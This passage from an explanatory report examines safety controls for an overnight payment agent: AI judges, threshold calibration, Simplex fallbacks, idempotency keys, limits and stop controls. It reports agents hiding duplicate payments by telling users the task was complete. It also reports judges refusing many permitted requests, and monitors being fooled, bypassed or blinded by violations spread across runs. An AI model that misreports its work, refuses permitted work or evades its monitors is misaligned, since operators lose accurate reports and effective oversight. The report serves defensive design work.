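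Anthropic and OpenAI measured their own products and chose or commissioned most of the tests. The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A company would have to test a judge on invoices to know how it would handle them.

### What the two errors add up to in a year

Suppose the payment agent proposes two bad payments a night, or 730 a year, and a judge reviews every payment. The next table shows what would happen at three of the error rates above. These rates come from programming, so the results are only an illustration.

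| Source of the rates | Misses | False blocks | Bad payments made per year | Good payments blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 124 | 2,900 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 48 | 62,000 |
| Ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% | 591 | 144,000 |

With both stages, the judge stops 606 bad payments a year. But good payments are so much more common that even a false-block rate of 0.4% stops about eight of them a night. A clerk would arrive to find about ten held invoices, only one or two of them bad. If five out of six holds are mistakes, the clerk may start releasing them without reading them, which would bring back approval fatigue.

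Using only the first stage would prevent another 76 bad payments a year but cause 59,000 more false blocks, or nearly 780 for each bad payment prevented. If a bad payment costs the company £1,200, this is worthwhile only if dealing with a false block costs less than about £1.54. That pays for less than five minutes of a clerk's time at £20 an hour, and false blocks also annoy suppliers.

Other judges face the same trade-off between missed actions and false blocks. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, auto mode allowed more unneeded actions than the other four defences, but it refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions permitted for a task. On the same set of actions, Progent refused 13.3% and CaMeL 32.3%. In Ji and colleagues' study, auto mode was stricter when requests concerned important systems. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, and its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

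### Calibrating a threshold

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, with higher scores for more suspicious actions. The company chooses a threshold and blocks every payment that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For each miss rate there is a lowest possible false-block rate, and Ray shows that no rule or combination of judges using the same information can get below it. Better information can lower this limit, so a judge that has the warehouse's carton count may do better than two judges that have only the delivery note.

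To choose a threshold, the company can collect *n* payments that it knows were bad and have the judge score them. For any threshold, let *k* be the number of these payments that would get through. The expected miss rate on future bad payments is at most (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), under assumptions described below. The company picks the highest threshold that keeps this figure within its target, because a higher threshold blocks fewer good payments. To keep the expected miss rate at or below 1%, it needs at least 99 known bad payments, and the judge must catch all of them. With 199, the judge can miss one.

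With too few calibration examples, no threshold can guarantee the target miss rate, so the judge has to block everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Each trial used half of those goals, 17 or 18, for calibration, so the lowest miss rate he could guarantee was just over 5%, and every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% target. Even with a 10% target, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

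Like the earlier check for unfamiliar invoices, the guarantee assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution. A new kind of fraud breaks this assumption, as does text that an attacker writes to mislead the judge. The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of examples, so the results from one company's threshold can be worse than the stated rate.

A guarantee for a whole night is much harder to get. Ray's simplest method divides the target by the number of actions, so to keep the chance of any miss among 2,000 invoices below 10%, the company would need at least 19,999 known bad payments. Treating each night as one example avoids the division, but the company then needs past nights on which somebody has checked every payment.

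Blocking can also change what the agent does next, so tests on recorded actions may not predict how the agent and judge will behave together. Ray ran a small agent 949 times without a judge and 949 times with one. The judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, five attacks succeeded only when the judge was present.

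### Errors that the agent and the judge share

A judge model does not get tired, and its job is narrower than the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. A separate model is not under that pressure because it has no task to finish.

The judge may still make the same mistakes as the agent, as copies of one model tend to. Ji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and Anthropic describes the judge as running on that model too. A judge from another developer might avoid some of the shared mistakes that come from the model, but not those that come from the information it receives.

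An AI approver can miss a violation because it sees too little of what the agent did. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a violation spread over two runs of an agent. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked three times. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the violation in all 30 trials, and one caught it in 17.

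The same thing can happen within one task. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request passes every check on the individual step, but it would give the auditor information the user had said not to send.

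Even a single command can have effects that its text doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary files and rebuilding a program. It can instead delete the source code, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. They built 102 dangerous tasks of this type and paired each with a harmless one that had the same request and command.

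Their judge read the full conversation but had no information about the command's effects. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When it also saw a report of what the command had done in a trial run, the false-block rate fell to 1.0% and the harm rate to 7.8%. When a model predicted the effects, the harm rate fell to 3.9%, but the false-block rate stayed at 61.8%. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. They used other developers' models as the agent and the judge, so this is evidence more about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product.

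Nobody can test a bank transfer and then undo it, so trial runs would not help with the payment itself. The company can still give the judge facts missing from the request, such as earlier payments against the same order.

Neither developer promises that its judge is safe. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts in August 2026, although no attack had succeeded in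 the test Anthropic commissioned.

### Whether judges respect permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges pay attention to permission itself. It uses 50 scenarios, each with four versions that involve the same action. Two versions contain valid permission for the action and two do not, for example because a manager has withdrawn the permission.

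Two of the eight judges made no mistakes on 160 test cases: Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built to apply written policies. A judge designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because actions such as an unauthorised refund contain nothing offensive. On another 1,215 requests, taken from public examples of access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but gpt-oss-safeguard was right only 84.2% of the time, mostly because it refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests.

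Some judges looked safe only because they were failing to answer. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed answer in a set format, it gave an unusable reply in about three-quarters of cases, and the software blocked the action each time. Of the 80 forbidden actions blocked in one run, the judge had correctly denied only 22, and the other 58 were blocked because its replies were unusable. Forcing the model to use the right format made every reply usable but also changed which permitted actions the judge approved. The payment agent's log should therefore record failed reviews separately from denials.

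Adding a second judge can do more harm than good. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one of the access-control requests. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree prevented that error but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. If a second judge rejected good invoices at the same rate, it would hold about 450 a night.

Sometimes a request does not make clear what the user has permitted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that, for each assumption behind an action, the agent must have seen evidence that settles it, have the user's confirmation, or tell the user about it while the action can still be undone. This is in line with a rule in American agency law that agents should not ordinarily act on an instruction if they ought to realise that it has conflicting interpretations.

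Nobody is available to confirm anything at one in the morning, and the payment may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone reads a message. The agent can therefore rely only on evidence it finds itself. For the printer paper, it could look for a warehouse record showing that the last two cartons arrived. If there is none, the agent should hold the invoice, however confident the judge is.

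## Handing control to a simpler fallback system

The payment agent can hold an invoice overnight because nothing happens to the invoice in the meantime. Ray's analysis of gates likewise relies on a blocked software action having no effect on the outside world, so blocking it cannot break a safety rule. But if a gate rejects a steering command in a car travelling at 70 miles an hour, the car keeps moving at that speed. A person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill if their insulin pump stops for too long. These systems need a safe action to replace the rejected one. It comes from a fallback controller, a simpler and better understood system that takes over when the main one may leave safe conditions.

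### The Simplex design

The standard way to arrange this is the Simplex architecture, an early form of which appears in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). It has three parts. The main controller performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks the main controller's output before it takes effect and selects which controller is in command.

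*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any. A quick pass through the result then shows whether it is in order. The slow program takes over if it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, so the output is always correct.

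A monitor usually can't check a steering command this way, because there may be no test for whether the command is correct. It only has to check that the fallback could still recover after the command. If so, the monitor allows the command, even though it may be wrong.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex software written for that aircraft. The other uses control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

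*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback only has to maintain or restore safety, so a car's fallback can just brake, even if the car never reaches its destination. The proof of safety doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. The main controller can even be a person. Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. These pumps have to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

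### When to switch

A system can be within the rules but unable to avoid breaking them. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can't stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs a stricter test, which is whether the system is in the safe set. This set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules indefinitely.

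Let *x* be the current state, *u* the action that the main controller proposes, *F*(*x*, *u*) the predicted state at the next check, and *S* the safe set. The switching rule is then:

```
if F(x, u) is in S:  carry out u
otherwise:           carry out the fallback's action
```

The monitor hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set. If the system starts in *S* and the predictions are right, it never leaves *S*, because every action the monitor allows leads to another state in *S*, and from any state in *S* the fallback can keep it there.

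For a van driving towards a wall, the state is its speed *v* and its distance *d* from the wall. The fallback applies the brakes fully. If the brakes take a time *t* to respond and then slow the van at a rate *a*, the van is in the safe set when

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *vt* is the distance the van covers before the brakes respond, and *v*²/(2*a*) is the distance it covers while braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. At double the speed it needs 20 + 100 = 120 metres.

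Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second, in which the van covers 2 metres. At 37.5 metres from the wall, the main controller proposes holding its speed. At the next check the van would be 35.5 metres away and need 35 to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the main controller had proposed speeding up to 20.3 m/s, the van would have needed 35.9 metres, and the monitor would have switched to the fallback. At 35.5 metres, holding the speed would leave only 33.5 metres at the next check, so the fallback brakes and the van stops half a metre from the wall.

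Half a metre is not much, so designers add a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the safe set according to how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

The safe set for an aircraft flying over mountains can't be written as one formula, as the van's can. The aircraft's monitor can instead simulate what the fallback would do from the predicted next state. The simulated path must stay within the rules and end in a condition that can last, such as being parked or flying in a safe circle. Hobbs and colleagues note that this adds to the computing the system must do while it runs, and that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors.

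Another advantage of simulation is that the fallback no longer needs its own proof. If the fallback produces a plan that fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that this is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one of their case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

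### Handing control back

If the monitor returns control as soon as the van is back in the safe set, the main controller may propose the same action again. Control can then switch back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Chattering wears out parts and is unpleasant for passengers.

One remedy is to leave the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps it in control for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle. Other designs wait for a person to return control, which doesn't work if nobody is on duty.

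A safety filter avoids switching altogether by changing the proposed action only as much as safety requires, so the van might ease off well before the wall instead of braking hard at the last moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as smoother but more demanding to compute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) counts chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters too, and presents Simplex as an alternative for machines with limited computing power. The paper also stresses that the switching rule can only be as good as the engineers' description of where the fallback can recover. If they can prove recovery only in a small region, the monitor has to take over early.

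### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover. As he called for the third time, the F-16 rolled upright and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

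The software responsible was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The pilot is the main controller, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5g. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision using navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began at that moment. It takes control when that path enters a safety buffer above the terrain, and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. The pilot can override it.

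A fallback system with more manoeuvres might save an aircraft in more situations, but engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly. The single manoeuvre also matches what pilots learn to do, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity helped pilots accept the system.

The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, which require flying close to the ground or another aircraft. It must also remain inactive when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre or when a component it depends on has failed. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes the second requirement as activating only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

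To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each dive, they measured how much longer the pilot could have waited and still avoided the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it isn't interrupting anything the pilot meant to do.

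That margin is smaller than designers of most safety systems would want, but false blocks are a particular problem here because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, leaving them with no protection. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which gives them less protection.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that an executive repeated that figure on 2 December 2026 when announcing a contract to fit the system to Israeli F-16s. Both counts show the system's benefit but leave out needless pull-ups,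 when it took control without cause.

The system could prevent many more crashes. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. The F-35 has had a version since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

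### Insulin delivery during sleep

A closed-loop insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death during the night. Too little lets acids build up in the blood (ketoacidosis), which can also be fatal. Stopping the pump is therefore a good fallback for a couple of hours but not for a whole night.

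The earliest automatic feature in insulin pumps stopped insulin delivery when glucose fell to a set level. Bergenstal and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, followed 247 people for three months. One group's pumps had this feature and could stop delivery for up to two hours. That group's exposure to low glucose at night, measured by both how low glucose went and for how long, was 37.5% lower than that of a group whose pumps did not stop automatically.

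Later systems also raise the dose, so they need an upper limit as well. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G limits how fast it can deliver background insulin automatically, based on the wearer's recent needs. If it stays at that limit for hours, it alerts the wearer, since the sensor may be wrong or the tube blocked. When the glucose signal disappears, the pump falls back in two steps, each needing less information than the mode before it. It delivers insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes, then returns to the schedule that the wearer and their doctor programmed, which is how pumps worked before they had sensors.

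In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) tested another system, Control-IQ, in a trial of 168 people. Those using it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, a gain of about two and a half hours a day. The comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump but no closed loop, stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person using the closed loop developed ketoacidosis. The trial tested the system as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from its limits and fallbacks.

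### Shielding learned controllers

Some controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gets a numerical reward for good results. Developers can subtract points for unsafe actions, but that only makes those actions less likely, whereas a shield prevents them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced shields for learned controllers. Before the controller runs, the shield uses a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state. It can then offer the controller only safe actions, or replace any unsafe action the controller chooses.

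For example, a robot is moving along a row of squares towards a wall at two squares a turn, with four empty squares ahead. Each turn, it can keep its speed or change it by one, up to a maximum of three. A speed of three would leave one empty square, and the robot would hit the wall on the next turn because it could slow only to two. The shield therefore forbids three and allows one or two. At a speed of two, the robot would have two squares left and could slow to one and then stop.

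The shield makes the same calculation as the van's monitor, but for every state in advance. This is easy for a robot that moves between a few squares, but impractical for a machine with many continuous measurements unless engineers simplify the model. Ray points out that shields need a finite model and a rule that software can check without error. A payment that depends on reading "38 ctns, 2 to follow" meets neither condition. Where the environment involves chance, later shields limit the probability of breaking the rule instead of guaranteeing that it is never broken.

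A shield can also operate during training, so that a robot can learn to avoid crashes without having to crash. Hobbs and colleagues called the best way to do this an open research question.

Recent measurements suggest that a robot's actions need to be monitored while they run as well as checked before they start. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested software that does both, in 1,000 randomised simulations of robots controlled by AI agents. The software, which was not a shield in the strict sense, stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and the methods it was compared with did about as well. When conditions changed partway through an action, monitoring reduced how often the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recovery attempts succeeded. These results come only from simulation, and the remaining rate of unsafe continuation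 is still far from the guarantee that Simplex aims for.

### Where the design fails

A monitor's predictions depend on its model of the world. Suppose the road is wet and the van's brakes slow it at 4 m/s² instead of 8. The monitor still hands over at 35.5 metres, as designed, and the van hits the wall at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). Engineers can guard against this by designing the monitor for the worst case, which means allowing 60 metres to stop. On dry days, the fallback then brakes about 25 metres earlier than it has to. Guarding against a wrong model therefore causes more needless switching, unless the van can measure how slippery the road is.

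The monitor can also go wrong along with the controller it checks if both use the same faulty sensor. The 737 MAX crashes showed how much harm an automatic system can do with one wrong reading. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar danger for Auto GCAS, where a navigation failure could lead the software to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The software therefore must not activate when a component it depends on has failed, even though this leaves the aircraft without protection. This is reasonable when a pilot may be able to fly the aircraft, but an aircraft without a pilot would need another fallback.

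A fallback system may be unable to act if it depends on the component that failed, as a crash in Taiwan illustrates. On 6 January 2026, an F-16V disappeared at night after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, which automatically steers a plane away from the ground, and the loss led to calls to install it sooner. But a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming its absence. He told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

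The monitor and the fallback are also software, and they have to run at every check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if a fault in the operating system crashes either of them. Sha's group worked on putting the simple controller on a separate chip, where such a fault cannot affect it.

When a system has several fallbacks, they can conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground near the edge of its permitted airspace, and the climb that avoids the ground may take it over the boundary. A system that ranks the dangers deals with the worst one first, and so may cross the boundary. One that considers them together can find a better manoeuvre but costs more to build. Each added part can also fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a fallback arrangement when a simple controller could do the job by itself.

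Some decisions have no simple, safe action to fall back on. Suppose a government agency uses an agent to decide claims for housing benefit. If the agent refuses a valid claim, someone may lose their home, and if it pays an invalid one, the claimant may later have to repay money they have already spent. Delaying the decision also does harm, which grows each week. Ray's finding that blocking is safe does not apply here, because his analysis leaves out the effects of delay. The agency could continue last month's payment to existing claimants for a limited time, much as an insulin pump reverts to a fixed rate, but this would not work for new claimants, who have no earlier payment.

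The payment agent is in a better position, because a supplier can usually wait a day. Its fallback could be an ordinary program that pays an invoice only if it matches the warehouse's carton count and the payment satisfies R1 and R2, and leaves the rest for a clerk. But the company can't let the agent run until the last safe moment, as the Air Force does with a pilot, because no equation predicts how close the agent is to making a bad payment, and the company may be unable to recover the money afterwards. The ordinary program would have to take over at the first sign of trouble, such as an unusual number of rejected payments, and the switch wouldn't reverse payments the agent had already made.

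## Retries, limits, stopping and undoing

The payment agent asks the bank to send £1,200 to the paper supplier, and no reply comes. Leach's post for Stripe, *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, lists three possible failures. The request may never have reached the server, the server may have failed partway through, or the payment may have succeeded and the reply got lost. The agent often can't tell from a timeout which failure happened. If it retries, it may pay twice, which none of the company's three rules for the agent forbids. If it gives up, the supplier may go unpaid.

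If one bank call in 200 times out, and half of those payments went through, retrying them all pays five invoices twice every night.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting a supplier's address to a given value is idempotent, but sending money is not. An idempotency key makes a payment request idempotent. The company's software creates a unique label for the payment and sends it with the request, and the bank's server stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server returns the stored result and sends no more money. The software can therefore safely retry until it gets an answer.

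According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the server also compares each repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. This would help if the model read the total as £1,200 the first time and £1,260 the second.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the main version of its system, and a later retry can start a new payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and check the account records to find out what happened. A nightly run can miss that limit, for example if a payment times out at 1.05 on Tuesday morning and the retry comes at 1.30 on Wednesday.

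The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one payment and differ between payments. The method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. A retry therefore gets a new key if a new period has begun or the model has reworded the payment reference. Combining the supplier's number with the invoice number would suit the payment agent better, because neither changes. The company also needs its own permanent list of paid invoices, since a supplier may resend an invoice after the bank has deleted the key.

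### Why checking before a retry is not enough

If a bank accepts no keys, the agent can check whether the payment went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this check in 25,930 runs of simulated office tasks, such as billing customers and announcing software releases. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. Checking could not prevent this because the agent saw no error.

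Li also proved that checking cannot rule out duplicates from delayed requests unless the delay has a known limit. A lost request and a slow one look identical until the slow one arrives, so an agent that retries after an hour will pay twice whenever the original takes longer than that. In tests with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking prevented duplicates in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys, agents avoided duplicates in 92% of runs and took about a minute.

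Offering a key for every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. When agents retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The remaining problems came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". It is safer to have ordinary software create and attach the key.

Many programming libraries retry failed calls automatically, without notifying the model. In Li's tests without universal keys, this lowered the share of runs with no duplicates or omissions from 72% to 50%. Agents that had no way to check an action duplicated it 13% of the time, compared with about 30% for those that could, because they usually asked a simulated operator instead. The payment agent has no operator at one in the morning, so without keys it should hold the invoice. Agents rarely disclosed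 duplicates in their reports, and in 90% of the runs that had one, they reported that they had completed the task.

### Resuming a run after a crash

Suppose the computer running the agent restarts after 1,140 invoices. To carry on from there, the software must have saved its progress as it went:

```
for each invoice not marked "done":
    if no payment is saved for it:
        save the amount, account and key
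    send the saved payment with its key
    save the bank's answer and mark the invoice "done"
```

If the crash comes before the payment, the restarted program sends the payment for the first time. If it comes after the payment but before the last line, the program sends the same request again, and the bank returns the stored result. The model does not reread the invoice in either case, so the amount cannot change.

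Recovery records have to survive the crash. *DeepSeek Harness*, a program for running agents, keeps its components and its recovery records in one process. In tests reported in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), it lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own state (its context and accumulated information) from the state of the world. If the company restores the agent from a midnight copy, the agent has no record of the 1,140 payments, but the suppliers still have the money. The company must therefore keep the payment record outside that copy, and the agent must read it before doing anything else.

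### Limits on steps, time, money and speed

An agent can also get stuck without causing an error or breaking a rule. If a delivery note is missing, the agent may search for it, find nothing, reword the search and try again indefinitely.

A limit on steps ends this kind of loop. If an ordinary invoice takes six calls, the company might allow 20. In their tests, Li allowed 40 calls per task, and Wu and colleagues allowed 60 steps. The company also needs a time limit, because a call that never returns uses only one step.

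Some loops continue across restarts. If a malformed invoice crashes the program, the durable inbox will deliver it again after the restart, and the program will crash again. The software should count attempts in the invoice's saved record and pass the invoice to a clerk after, say, three.

R2 caps the payments to each supplier but not the total for the night. If 2,000 invoices average £1,200, a normal night costs £2.4 million. A nightly cap of £3 million leaves room for busy nights, but on a normal night it would also allow £600,000 in extra payments.

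A limit on payments per hour gives people time to react. The agent normally makes about 500 an hour. If the limit is 600 and an alert takes half an hour to wake somebody who can stop the run, at most 300 payments, worth £360,000, go out in the meantime. Without the limit, a fault could send the whole batch in minutes.

### Circuit breakers, stop controls and expiring permission

A circuit breaker is software that blocks calls to a service after repeated failures. If five calls to a bank's service fail in a row, it might block further calls for ten minutes, then let one through as a test and resume normal work if that call succeeds. For occasional failures, Leach recommends doubling the wait after each attempt and adding a random amount, so that programs that failed together do not all retry at once and overload the server.

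A circuit breaker that only counts errors will not catch payments that succeed but should never have gone out. It needs another trigger to catch those, such as more payments than invoices.

A stop control ends a run in progress. It should work outside the model, for instance by making the gate reject every payment, because a message telling the agent to stop is an instruction it might not follow. The stop can take effect immediately or after the current invoice.

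Stop controls depend on someone noticing the problem, whereas an expiring permission stops the system unless it is renewed. The gate might allow payments for only ten minutes at a time, and a separate monitoring program would renew the permission whenever it confirmed that the ledger matched the bank's records. If that program crashed, payments would stop when the permission expired. Some trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver fails to respond. The renewal has to depend on checking the records, since a timer would go on renewing the permission even while the agent paid the wrong people.

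| Control | Who or what triggers it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Step or time limit | A counter or clock in the software | One unfinished invoice, possibly with a payment in doubt |
| Spending limit | The gate, before a payment that would exceed it | Unpaid invoices that wait for a person |
| Hourly limit | The gate, when payments come too fast | A queue that resumes in the next hour |
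| Circuit breaker | Repeated failures or a mismatch in the totals | One service blocked, while other work can continue |
| Stop control | A person or a monitoring program | No new payments, but the bank may complete those it already has |
| Expiring permission | The lack of a renewal | The same as a stop control, possibly with nobody aware of it |

After any of these, the software has to compare its record with the bank's before it resumes. A system that controls something physical may need to hand over to a fallback controller instead of halting.

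### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its trading software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. No AI was involved. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to make it stop.

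In late July 2012, Knight installed code for a new trading programme. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, so the setting still started Power Peg there, and nobody checked the work. If a written rule had required a second person to check the installation, Knight could have found the mistake before trading began.

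Knight's next chance to catch the fault came on the morning itself. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. A proper alert would have given staff almost an hour and a half to find it.

Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but that information never reached the software sending the new ones. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

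Senior staff at Knight could see large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But no software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it or raise an alarm. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped new orders in about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid blocking legitimate trades, but the unwanted positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in less than a minute.

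Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system, so engineers looked for the fault while it was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version of software only helps if that version is safe. The engineers could have disconnected all eight servers without knowing the cause.

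Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

### Undoing what has already happened

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has completed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: those that have no effect, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can make up for at a known cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. Its draft ratings of 536 agent tools put 333 in the first class and 115 in the last, so more than half of the tools that change anything are rated irreversible. These ratings are uncertain. When one author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more serious class.

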